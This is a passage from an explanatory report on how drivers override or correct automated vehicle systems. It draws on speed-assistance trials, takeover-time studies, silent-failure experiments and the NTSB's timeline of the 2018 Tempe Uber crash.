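Overriding a correct limit in order to speed is more dangerous than driving with a limiter that nobody can override, but roughly as dangerous as driving without ISA. Allowing the override therefore mainly reduces ISA's benefit, and trials give some idea of by how much.

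### What drivers do when they can override

NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has reviewed the field trials. In the longest trial it describes in detail, 284 drivers used an accelerator that pushed back when they exceeded the limit. Their speeds dropped at first and then rose somewhat, but stayed below their pre-trial level for the 5 to 11 months of the trial. In a Maryland trial that used only alerts, 78 drivers with past speeding citations cut the distance they drove above the limit by 22% on average. Their speeding began to increase again within two weeks of the alerts ending.

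Both warnings and overridable resistance can reduce speeding while they are on. These trials don't show which works better, because the drivers, countries and measures differed. The NHTSA cites an estimate by Carsten and Tate (2001) that a limiter drivers can neither override nor switch off would probably bring the largest safety benefits. Carsten and Tate calculated this from the relationship between speed and crashes, so it depends on how accurate the limits are and on drivers accepting the system.

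A 2014 study by van der Pas and others, which the NHTSA cites, found that serious offenders were more likely than other drivers to override or disable ISA. The NHTSA's summary doesn't give the rates. This finding weighs against allowing an override, because the drivers who could benefit most from a limiter are the most likely to override or disable it. Estimating the remaining benefit from the limiter's average rate of use would therefore overstate it.

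The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, estimates that purely visual warnings could reduce fatal collisions by about 5% to 10%, while a resisting pedal or speed control could reduce them by 20% to 25%, even though drivers can override both. ETSC also cites an estimate by TRL, a British transport laboratory, that about 1,300 more people would die each year if every car and van in the EU had advisory rather than assisting ISA. TRL gave that figure in a letter to ETSC, so outsiders can't easily check how it was calculated.

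These benefits shrink further when drivers switch the system off. ETSC asked the navigation company TomTom how people used the audible speed warning in its AmiGO app. Of more than 100,000 drivers, 79% had turned the warning on, and 30% of those had later turned it off. If 30% of drivers switched off an assisting system, its benefit of 20% to 25% would fall to between 14% and 17.5%, assuming they were average drivers. A survey by ACEA, the carmakers' association, found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off an acoustic system. Intentions in a survey are weaker evidence than behaviour in an app. But the app's users had chosen to turn the sound on, so they may have been less likely to turn it off than drivers of new cars, where it's on from the start.

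ETSC also commissioned a simulator experiment on what drivers will tolerate. In *ISA Interface Study* (2020), Carsten, Ezenwa and colleagues had 30 people drive a 14-kilometre route once without ISA and then once with each of five versions. Recorded phone messages made the drivers feel hurried. They could override every version but couldn't switch any of them off. To override the speed control, they had to push the accelerator by at least 30% of its full travel within a quarter of a second.

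The drivers found all five versions useful, but only speed control without vibration had a positive average satisfaction score, 0.23 on a scale from −2 to 2. The sound scored −0.78 and the vibrating pedal −0.80. Carsten and colleagues recommended speed control without vibration, followed by the resisting pedal. Neither significantly lowered the drivers' average speed at any speed limit, while the sound and the vibrating pedal both did in 30 mph zones. The study is better evidence about annoyance than about safety, because a limiter can only lower speeds above the limit, and British drivers mostly keep to the limit anyway.

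Better evidence on real use should come from manufacturers, which the delegated regulation requires to report how far people drive with ISA on and off, and how far they drive while observing or overriding the displayed limit. But these totals don't show whether the displayed limit was correct, so they can't be used to distinguish drivers who were correcting an error from drivers who were speeding.

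### The case for a temporary override, and the objections

ETSC wants a speed limiter that the driver can briefly override. ETSC's *Briefing* (2017) gives the example of a driver overtaking a lorry on a motorway when the limit drops. The driver presses the accelerator hard, finishes overtaking and slows down, and the limiter then resumes. If the driver stays above the limit for several seconds, the car should sound a warning.

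On a motorway, that driver could usually drop back behind the lorry instead. The example is stronger on a two-lane road. Suppose a car doing 100 km/h is passing a lorry doing 80 and still has 40 metres to gain. That takes about 7 seconds. If the limiter slows the car to 90, it takes about 14, and the car spends the extra time facing oncoming traffic. Drivers shouldn't start an overtake that requires speeding, but the limit may drop after the car has pulled out.

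A temporary override also gives drivers less reason to use the off switch. If one false limit covers a single kilometre of a 40-kilometre journey, overriding it leaves ISA working for the other 39. If the driver switches ISA off instead, it may stay off for the rest of the journey. ETSC accepts an off switch to make ISA more acceptable to the public, but wants it to take more effort than an override. In 2017 it proposed that drivers hold a button for several seconds, and in its later response to the draft regulation it called for a sequence of actions. The adopted regulation doesn't include that requirement.

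Some motoring and safety groups are more concerned with how much drivers will tolerate. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, explains in *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* that drivers can briefly override intelligent speed assistance (ISA) to get past a hazard. Thatcham objects that a car can pass the EU's test and still be wrong so often that drivers switch ISA off. Brake, a road-safety charity, also wants driver assistance designed so that it doesn't annoy people. These objections support better data and quieter warnings, but they don't show that drivers use the override well.

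Other campaigners think the current rules give some drivers too much freedom. Jervis's *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* reports a July 2026 call for compulsory limiters for repeat offenders. The year before, British authorities had caught more than 270,000 people doing over 40 mph in 30 mph zones. The call fits the finding that serious offenders override more often. The NHTSA also cites a study that found that requiring ISA for high-risk groups, such as young drivers and people convicted of serious speeding, was the most cost-effective partial scheme. A false limit would still slow an offender's car, so these limiters would need either very accurate data or some way to handle errors.

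The EU may reconsider how much control all drivers keep over the limiter. In July 2026, Auto Świat's *Nie zmusili kierowców do przepisowej jazdy* reported a leaked Commission plan to have cars brake when they exceed the limit, starting in 2030. The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026) also reported that the Commission was examining automatic slowing. Automatic slowing is already legal if the driver can override it. Removing the override would require changing Regulation 2019/2144 itself, because the Commission's technical rules must comply with it.

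### Would better data remove the need for an override?

In its response to the draft regulation, ETSC asked for systems that find the right limit for at least 99% of signs that state a limit and at least 95% of signs that only imply one. A driver who meets 20 changes of limit a day meets 7,300 a year. At the BMW's error rate, about 700 of those limits would be wrong, and a 99% system would still get 73 wrong. If half of those 73 were too low, the driver would need to correct one about every ten days.

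Better data would thus remove most, but not all, of the corrections, and wouldn't help the driver who is halfway past a lorry when the limit drops. Public acceptance is a separate problem. In a Swedish study cited by the NHTSA, only about half of drivers would accept ISA they couldn't control, while a majority would accept it if they could. Some of those who would reject it without control may distrust the data, but some probably just want to choose their own speed, and more accurate maps won't change their minds.

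Better data would weaken the case for an override that is equally easy at all times. A manufacturer could require a firmer press when a clearly read sign and a recent map agree, and a lighter one when they conflict. EU rules seem to allow this, as long as the driver doesn't have to press the pedal to the floor. The rules already require the display to show a question mark beside a limit that is assumed rather than known. Requiring a firmer press would still let a determined driver speed, but speeding would take more deliberate effort. It would also slow the driver's correction when both sources are wrong, for example because the mapmaker copied a misplaced sign.

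A fixed cap on top speed avoids the data problem because it doesn't depend on which road the car is on. Lorries and buses in the EU already have one. ETSC wants to keep those caps and add a limit of 100 km/h for vans, with overridable ISA at lower speeds. Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) notes that some carmakers permanently limit the top speed of their cars. But a fixed cap doesn't stop a driver from doing 50 km/h in a 30 zone outside a school. Preventing that requires a system that uses the local limit, which it can currently get wrong.

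## How often do people correct an automated system's mistake in time?

How often drivers correct a mistake in time depends on the task. A false speed limit is easy to correct if the driver notices it and has a few seconds to spare, but other mistakes leave less time, and some drivers don't notice them at all. A driver who gets a takeover request only has to respond to it, while a driver facing a silent failure has to notice the error without any warning. In either case, the driver must then choose the right correction, such as braking for a stationary car rather than swerving into an occupied lane.

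Experiments on test tracks and public roads suggest that nearly all drivers can respond to a takeover request that comes early enough. Correcting an error is much harder when the system gives no warning. The share of drivers who failed to correct such an error in time ranged from zero to 89%, depending on the error and on what else the drivers were doing.

### Responding to a takeover request

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually define that input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10% of its travel. The review cites a meta-analysis by Zhang and others that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the means it combined ranged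 from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment without an emergency in which individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

The table gives some of the results that Liang and colleagues collected. The standard deviation shows how much the drivers within each group differed.

| Drivers and situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, watching a video, urgent, warned by light and vibration | 1.88 s | 0.80 s |
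| Young, no other task, urgent, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Young, on the phone, urgent, heavy traffic | 3.66 s | 1.24 s |
| Young, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Older, reading, not urgent, light traffic | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so even when the mean is 4.33 seconds, some drivers may need more than the seven seconds' notice given in many experiments. If the older readers' times followed a lognormal distribution, a common curve with such a tail, about 8% of them would need more than seven seconds and about 1% more than ten. Under Regulation 157, a car can start bringing itself to a stop ten seconds after a takeover request.

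Those percentages may be too high for an emergency, because the readers had no reason to hurry. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses to conflicts* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) cites an estimate that each extra second of notice adds 0.27 seconds to the takeover time. Liang and colleagues also discuss records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers' vehicles, where the average was much shorter, at 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' test drivers were probably more alert than someone reading a magazine, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly ordinary owners would take over.

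Takeover time also ends at the first input, when the driver may not yet know what is happening on the road. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), 30 people rode in a simulated Level 3 car on public roads and each received four takeover requests. Everyone switched the automation off within ten seconds. But in 72% of cases the driver first looked at the instrument display, where the request appeared, and about 5% switched the automation off without looking ahead first. Drivers looked at the road less than in ordinary driving for up to 15 seconds after the request, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 460 metres.

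A driver therefore needs time after the first input as well as before it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the notice researchers recommended left a further 6 seconds. Far more notice isn't necessarily better, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

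When notice is short, drivers also correct less skilfully. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Gold and others in which drivers using automation had 5 or 7 seconds to respond to a hazard. They did worse than people who had been driving manually. Some left their lane or steered late, and their accelerations were two to three times as strong. Much of this may be due to having less time to respond, rather than to a loss of skill. A manual driver already has hands on the wheel and eyes on the road when the hazard appears, while a driver using automation first has to put down a phone.

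### When the car gives no warning

Victor and others published a test-track experiment on silent failures in 2018. Seventy-six Volvo employees each supervised a driver-assistance system for 30 minutes while following another car. A person hidden from the driver's view simulated the system, steering and controlling the speed almost perfectly. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary garbage bag or inflatable car about three seconds away. The test car neither reacted nor gave a warning.

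Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Pipkorn's video analysis found that the drivers were looking at the road, so inattention doesn't explain the crashes. All but one showed surprise at the obstacle. Some drivers crashed without ever putting their hands on the wheel, but requiring hands on the wheel neither prevented crashes nor made drivers steer sooner.

In interviews afterwards, the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Those who avoided the obstacle had doubted that it would, or had not expected it to. The interviews alone would be weak evidence, because a driver who has just hit something has a motive to blame the car. But the drivers' ratings of their trust in the system are consistent with the interviews. High-trust drivers generally responded later than low-trust drivers, and only high-trust drivers crashed.

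Drivers steered at about the same time for the garbage bag as for the inflatable car, which weakens the objection that running over a bag can be a reasonable choice. The closed track may still have made drivers more willing to wait, since they could assume that the experimenters would not let them get hurt.

Drivers can wait too long to correct a system that fails to brake, because a working system would also let the car get closer before braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the system normally brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It would have to start braking 50 metres from the obstacle. If the driver realises at that point that the car isn't braking and takes one more second to react, 30 metres remain. The driver must then brake at 6.7 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road. If the driver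 hesitates for another half second, only 20 metres remain, and stopping would take 10 metres per second squared. Most cars can't brake that hard, so the driver would have to swerve.

Pipkorn and colleagues repeated the inflatable-car experiment with simulated Level 3 automation. Seventeen drivers received a takeover request 9 seconds before they would reach the obstacle, and 16 received one 18 seconds before. None of the 33 crashed. If each had faced the earlier experiment's 28% crash risk, the chance of no crashes would have been about 1 in 40,000. But a car can't request a takeover for an obstacle it has failed to detect.

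A comparison group of 15 drivers in the same experiment used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver. They received no takeover request, and none of them crashed either. If each driver had a 28% risk of crashing, a group of 15 would get through without a crash less than once in 100 times. The group is small, and comparing separate experiments is risky, but the result suggests that the danger comes partly from automation that does nearly everything while the driver stays responsible. The cruise-control drivers knew that the car wouldn't steer around anything, so they had less reason to wait for it to act.

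In a study by TU Dresden and the inspection company DEKRA, even more drivers did not correct silent failures in time. According to TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), 36 people rode several uneventful laps of a test circuit in an automated car. Then, without warning, the car drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted slowly towards the opposite lane or swerved around an obstacle that wasn't there. A takeover counted as successful only if the driver took the correct action before the point of a possible collision.

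Among drivers who only had to watch, 24% to 61% of takeovers failed, depending on the error. Among those doing a task on a tablet, 58% to 89% failed. These figures combine drivers who noticed too late with drivers who noticed but did the wrong thing. The errors also required different responses: braking at the stop line, steering to correct the drift, and holding the car straight during the false swerve. Some drivers may have seen little reason to stop at a line on a closed circuit, so the failure rate may be lower on a public road.

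### Errors that drivers can feel

Drivers did much better when the error moved the car sideways and they were already paying attention. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues, all of whom worked for BMW, tested 20 drivers on highways in Phoenix, Arizona, at about 65 to 70 mph. The drivers had their hands off the wheel when a safety driver in the passenger seat triggered a steering error that sent the car towards the shoulder. Each driver faced one error with an urgent warning and a later one without.

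All 20 drivers controlled both errors. In the 18 drives with usable video, they reacted 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the car began to drift, and faster when they had a warning. Several put a wheel over the lane marking. A few steered so hard that the safety driver helped to stabilise the car. Such an overreaction could cause a crash if the car had been manoeuvring correctly. Eight of the 18 drivers interviewed believed that the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving, but they still reacted quickly.

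When a car drifts, the driver immediately sees the view shift and feels the car move, whereas a car that fails to brake carries on as before. This probably explains part of the difference from Victor's experiment, but Witt and colleagues also tested drivers in easier conditions. The safety driver triggered errors only when the driver was attentive and no other vehicle was close. The study shows that attentive drivers can usually correct a sudden steering error, but not how often drivers would be attentive when one occurred. Even if none of 20 drivers failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

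The design of the override also affects how quickly drivers respond. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The simulated car drove at 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated run, the car failed to detect one motorcycle and steered into its path. The drivers could steer but had no control over the pedals.

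In half of these runs, the driver and the system steered together, and the driver could feel the system's torque in the wheel. In the other half, the system stopped steering once the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres, far below the 9.5 that Regulation 79 permits. Drivers reacted considerably faster when they shared the steering, by about 1.3 standard deviations, because a driver already working with the wheel doesn't have to take hold of it first. They also used less force and kept a somewhat longer time to collision with the motorcycle.

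Every driver experienced eight of these failures in about 14 minutes, after being warned that the system might cause collisions. They had good reason to stay alert, so the experiment can't show how well they would respond to an error that occurs once a year. It does give a reason to distrust drivers' own impressions, because they tended to report having more control after runs in which they had reacted more slowly, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted.

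### Thousands of takeovers on the road

Recordings of everyday driving avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. In about 60% of these takeovers, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at something like a red light, with no obvious connection to an error. Counting takeovers therefore greatly overstates how often drivers correct mistakes, and it also leaves out the mistakes that nobody corrected.

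As mentioned earlier, the minimum time to collision was lower after disengagement than before it in 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. This is partly because braking takes time and partly because of how the comparison works. If the time to collision has been falling steadily, its lowest value before disengagement is the last one, so any further fall counts as a worse outcome, even if the driver reverses it a tenth of a second later.

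More reassuringly, most of these conflicts seem to have ended within seconds. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that half the conflicts had ended within 2.1 seconds and about three-quarters within five. They counted a conflict as ended when, for at least a second, the car was no longer closing in or the time to collision was back at its earlier level. These estimates assume that the conflicts they lost track of would have ended at a similar rate.

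The recordings still can't show whether the overrides caused danger or prevented crashes, because nobody knows what the cars would have done if the drivers hadn't intervened. Researchers could try to estimate this by replaying each approach in a simulation of the system's own braking.

Videos that people post online are even more selective. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, gathered 277 clips of automated cars making mistakes such as weaving or changing lanes dangerously. Online participants watched the clips, and the main result is that two-thirds of them failed to recognise the risk beforehand. The paper calls these participants drivers, but they were not at the wheel, so the result is weak evidence of how often real drivers step in.

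### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat could take control at any time with the steering wheel, either pedal or a button. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

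The table follows the NTSB's timeline, parts of which also appear in the trade publication Smart Cities Dive and in *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | The car detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s before | The software keeps changing its label for her, between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and discards her previous movement each time |
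| 1.5 s before | She is partly in the car's lane; the software treats her as stationary and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s before | The software identifies a bicycle moving into the car's path, abandons the plan and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s before | The car starts to slow gradually and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 s before | The operator takes the wheel, which switches the automation off |
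| 0.7 s after impact | The operator brakes |

The software could not predict that Herzberg would cross because it restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. As a result, it detected an object more than five seconds before the crash but did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Neither of the car's automatic safeguards was available at the time. Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's computer was driving, and Uber had disabled its own system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. KPBS (2019) reported from the investigation that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

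Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking for false alarms, and to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the alert sounded only after the delay, so an operator who wasn't looking got no warning during it. At about 40 mph, the car covered 18 of the remaining 21 metres in that second. Braking hard straight away might have cut the impact speed to between 10 and 15 mph.

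Stopping in time would have been much easier for an operator who saw Herzberg earlier. Braking at 3.6 metres per second squared from 2.5 seconds before impact would have been enough. The NTSB reported that the road was dry and had street lighting, but the operator was watching a video on a phone (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

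The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its testing unit had no separate safety division. Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact.

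Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The override in this car worked, but Uber relied on it in place of automatic emergency braking. That would have been reasonable only if operators reliably noticed the software's errors within a second or two. Uber had disabled the emergency functions because they were unreliable, so it had evidence that its software made mistakes, which made it more important that operators were watching.

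### Why rare errors weaken vigilance

The Tempe operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB. Monitoring a system that is working correctly is harder than it sounds. George and colleagues cite research showing that people who switch from driving to monitoring have too little to do, become less engaged and react more slowly. This can happen even to people who distrust the system.

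Experience can also teach drivers to expect that the system will cope. Suppose a driver sees an obstacle and the car hasn't braked yet. The probability that the system has failed is

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{no braking yet}) = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,q}$$

Here $f$ is the share of obstacles that the system misses and $q$ is the chance that a working system would not yet have started braking. Suppose $q$ is 10%. If the system misses one obstacle in ten, a lack of braking means there is a 53% chance that it has failed. If it misses one in a thousand, the chance is only 1%. Drivers learn something similar from months of uneventful driving, without doing the calculation, so an obstacle ahead with no braking yet looks normal to the driver of a good system, though it would alarm the driver of a poor one.

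A driver should usually brake even if the chance of a crash is only 1%, because a crash is much worse than an unnecessary slowdown on an empty road. Victor's experiment suggests that many people instead act on what they expect to happen. Their expectation is nearly always correct, so ordinary driving rarely gives them a reason to change it.

A more reliable system can still be safer, even if its driver misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system makes a serious error every 100 hours and the driver misses 5% of them. That leaves 5 uncorrected errors in 10,000 hours. A more reliable system makes one every 1,000 hours, but its less vigilant driver misses 30%, which leaves 3. If the errors were equally severe, the more reliable system would cause more harm only if its driver missed over half of them. The TU Dresden results suggest that drivers could miss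 that many, particularly while using a tablet.

Carmakers try to keep drivers vigilant with reminders to look at the road or hold the wheel. Victor's drivers received such reminders, and more than a quarter still crashed. Pipkorn cites a more encouraging study by Llaneras and others, in which drivers who ignored the reminders had to take hold of the wheel and switch the system back on. Those drivers coped better when the car drifted out of its lane. Pipkorn suggests making inattentive drivers first rest their hands on the wheel, then resist its movement, and finally do some of the steering. This approach might also help drivers avoid an obstacle ahead, since the cruise-control drivers who had to steer all did so, but none of these experiments tested it.

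## What happens when a driver overrides a system that was right?

A driver who distrusts the car is more likely to catch its errors, but may also interrupt a manoeuvre that would have worked. Suppose a Level 3 car swerves around a stopped vehicle while the driver is reading. The driver looks up, sees the car heading into the next lane and grabs the wheel. If the swerve was correct, overriding it can cause a crash that the car would have avoided.

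The total harm from overriding a system that was right depends on how often drivers do it and how badly it turns out. Some experiments force drivers to intervene and measure how well they do it, while others leave the choice to the driver.

### When a sound tells drivers to take over

In *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control*, Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022) tested 60 people in a driving simulator. Each went through eight double lane changes, in which the car swerves out of its lane to avoid an obstacle and then returns. A sound signalled the driver to take over during the manoeuvre and finish it by hand.

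The drivers responded very quickly in every condition, but they braked and steered more than necessary, which made them more likely to leave the lane or collide. They rated the more dangerous situations as more dangerous, so a failure to notice the danger probably doesn't explain the overreaction.

An earlier simulator experiment by Roche, Thüring and Trukenbrod (2020) put 42 drivers through nine critical braking situations. According to *Do you trust me?* (2023), a study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute and Ford, these drivers also tended to overreact by braking too hard or changing lanes unnecessarily.

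Braking too hard can be dangerous when another car is close behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the automated car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is enough to avoid the obstacle, the gap never falls below about 19 metres. If its driver takes over at the start and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car behind hits it about three seconds later, with a speed difference of nearly 50 km/h.

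The most important limitation of both Roche experiments is that drivers were intervening in response to a sound, so the results can't show how often people choose to intervene. The sound may also have affected how well they did, since some participants would otherwise have left the car alone and others might have waited for an easier moment. On the other hand, they faced the same kind of situation eight or nine times and knew what the sound meant, whereas a driver on a real road may be making their first emergency swerve.

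### Why it is hard to finish the system's manoeuvre

In a swerve, the steering must reverse at the right moment, and a driver who takes over halfway may reverse it too late. Suppose a car moves 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane in 2.5 seconds. Halfway through, it is travelling sideways at about 2.8 metres per second. If the system switches off at that moment and the driver takes half a second to start steering back, the car drifts an extra 1.4 metres. The lane leaves 0.8 metres to spare on each side of the car, so the car ends up 0.6 metres over the far line, even if the driver then steers exactly as the system would have.

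The driver can make up for the delay by steering harder. Ending up in the middle of the lane would now take a sideways acceleration of about 11 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. Staying just inside the line would take about 3.4, if the driver reached that value at once. Some hard steering is therefore sensible after a late start, although Roche's drivers steered harder than they needed to.

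Wang and Zhou found that in everyday Level 2 driving, braking peaks shortly after disengagement and then declines, while steering activity stays high for several seconds. Most of these takeovers were ordinary, but the results suggest that a driver who interrupts a swerve has to get right both the first movement and the several seconds of steering that follow.

Tyre grip makes this harder because braking and steering draw on the same grip. Roughly, the car can follow the driver's commands only while

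$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le \mu g$$

Here $a_x$ is the braking deceleration, $a_y$ is the sideways acceleration, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On a dry road, the limit $\mu g$ is about 9 metres per second squared. A swerve with a sideways acceleration of 8 leaves only about 4 for braking. If the driver brakes harder than that, the tyres can't provide both forces, and the car turns less sharply than the system planned. Anti-lock brakes and stability control help the driver keep control but can't increase the grip available.

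Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022), in *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*, found more rear-end collisions when a manoeuvre used a larger share of the available grip, a measure called traction usage. This doesn't prove that the overrides caused the collisions, because braking that uses more grip also leaves less room for error when nobody intervenes.

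### Inputs the driver doesn't intend

A driver can also oppose a correct manoeuvre without deciding to, because their arms may tense and resist when the motor suddenly turns the wheel. In *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, Fricke, Schieben and colleagues (2015) put 40 people in a simulator in which the car steered automatically as a collision became inevitable. Most held on to the wheel. On a second drive, the researchers told them to hold it loosely.

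*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) also warns that startled drivers may fight the steering and undermine the car's attempt to avoid a crash. Under Regulation 79's 50-newton limit, the same force that lets a driver stop a false swerve also lets a frightened driver with locked arms stop a necessary one.

The car's movement can also push the driver's body against the controls, an effect known as biodynamic feedthrough. Venrooij explains in *Measuring, modeling and mitigating biodynamic feedthrough* that acceleration can move a person's arms and hands involuntarily. If the hands are on the wheel, this can turn it.

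How much it turns the wheel depends on where the hands are. When a car swerves left, the driver's body tends to move right relative to the car. Hands on the upper half of the wheel then push it to the right, against the swerve. The torque is roughly

$$\tau = m\,a\,h$$

where $m$ is the part of the arms' mass that pushes on the wheel, $a$ is the sideways acceleration and $h$ is the height of the hands above the wheel's centre.

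Suppose $m$ is 4 kilograms, which is only a guess, and $a$ is 5 metres per second squared, the peak acceleration in *Volunteer kinematics and reaction in lateral emergency maneuver tests*, a study of how people's bodies and muscles respond to sudden manoeuvres. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, the torque is then 3.8 newton-metres with both hands at the top, 1.9 with the hands at ten and two o'clock, and zero at nine and three. A torque of 1.9 newton-metres is well below Regulation 79's maximum of 9.5, but it is more than nine times the threshold that George and colleagues used in their simulator, so a swerve could itself trigger an override at that threshold.

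An unintended input can also reinforce itself. If the driver's foot is resting on the brake when the car slows sharply, the leg moves forward and presses the pedal harder, which slows the car more. Sövényi and Gillespie, in *Cancellation of Biodynamic Feedthrough in Vehicle Control Tasks*, warn that this kind of loop can produce sustained oscillations.

### When the override helps anyway

Overriding a system that is working correctly doesn't always increase risk. Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, in *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles*, studied what happened when drivers in a simulator interrupted the car's response to an imminent collision. The collision risk fell when no vehicle was alongside and rose when one was.

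Overriding automatic braking by steering can make sense, because the driver can sometimes avoid an obstacle when it's too late to stop. At 30 metres per second, stopping at 8 metres per second squared takes 56 metres. Moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 27 metres. But if there is a car in the next lane, steering causes a different collision.

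A driver who overrides the system may not know whether it was right. Someone who has been reading hasn't checked the mirrors, while the car's sensors may have been tracking a neighbouring vehicle for some time. For this reason, Homma and colleagues suggest that the system should sometimes inhibit the driver's steering.

*Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2023) reports that many drivers intervened in a second experiment, in which the system steered to avoid the collision. Drivers who intervened when the sideways force was particularly high tended to increase the risk, as expected from the limit on tyre grip. The timing of an override can therefore matter as much as its direction.

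### When drivers are free to leave the car alone

On a test track in Virginia, nearly all drivers let the car finish a correct manoeuvre. *Do you trust me?* recruited 36 people aged 30 to 75, who first spent about two hours on public roads in a car that appeared to be automated but was steered by a person in the back seat. On the track, the car followed another vehicle at about 45 mph until a cardboard box appeared in the lane ahead. The test car then either braked to a stop or swerved around the box, at a planned 3 metres per second squared.

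Only 2 of the 34 drivers with usable video intervened, one during braking and one during a swerve. Another nine reached for the wheel but let the car continue. Inattention only partly explains why so few intervened, because 22 of the 34 were looking ahead just before the manoeuvre began.

Two drivers intervened, both by pressing the brake. One did so 3.0 seconds into the braking manoeuvre and then steered around the box, perhaps copying the vehicle ahead. The other braked 2.3 seconds into the swerve and didn't steer until the car had finished changing lanes. Both stopped safely, and neither overreacted as Roche's drivers had. But two cases are weak evidence of how dangerous such overrides are, because even if half ended badly, there would be a one in four chance of both going well.

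Two interventions among 34 drivers are also compatible with a true intervention rate of about 1% to 20%. The participants had two reasons to stay passive that an owner alone in the car would not have. They knew that someone in the back seat could take over with a second set of controls, and the researchers had told them that the track drive would show them the manoeuvres the car was capable of.

The manoeuvre was also mild. A swerve at 3 metres per second squared uses about a third of the grip on a dry road and leaves about 8.5 metres per second squared for braking, so a clumsy input was unlikely to make the tyres slide. The car was also 78 metres from the box, or nearly four seconds away, when it began to respond. (The paper elsewhere gives 1.5 seconds, which doesn't match its reported distance and speed.) The results don't show what drivers would do in a violent swerve close to an obstacle.

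Two hours of use also can't show how the rate would change over months of ownership. Drivers might intervene less as they got used to the car, or more if it had braked unnecessarily a few times.

Becker and colleagues tested harder braking in two simulator studies with 100 participants in total. Participants heard no alert to take over. According to *Do you trust me?*, they intervened in 15.7% to 25.5% of cases when another vehicle cut in and the car braked, and some of these interventions led to collisions. The gap to the other vehicle was 0.05 to 0.31 seconds of travel, which would be 1.5 to 9.5 metres at 110 km/h.

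Becker and colleagues varied participants' trust by changing the reliability of the automation they used first. Participants were more likely to take over when their trust was low and when the vehicle ahead was closer. In Victor's experiment on silent failures, only drivers with high trust crashed. Making drivers more suspicious could therefore prevent some crashes that the system would cause but lead to others that it would have avoided.

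### Overriding a cautious system in a city street

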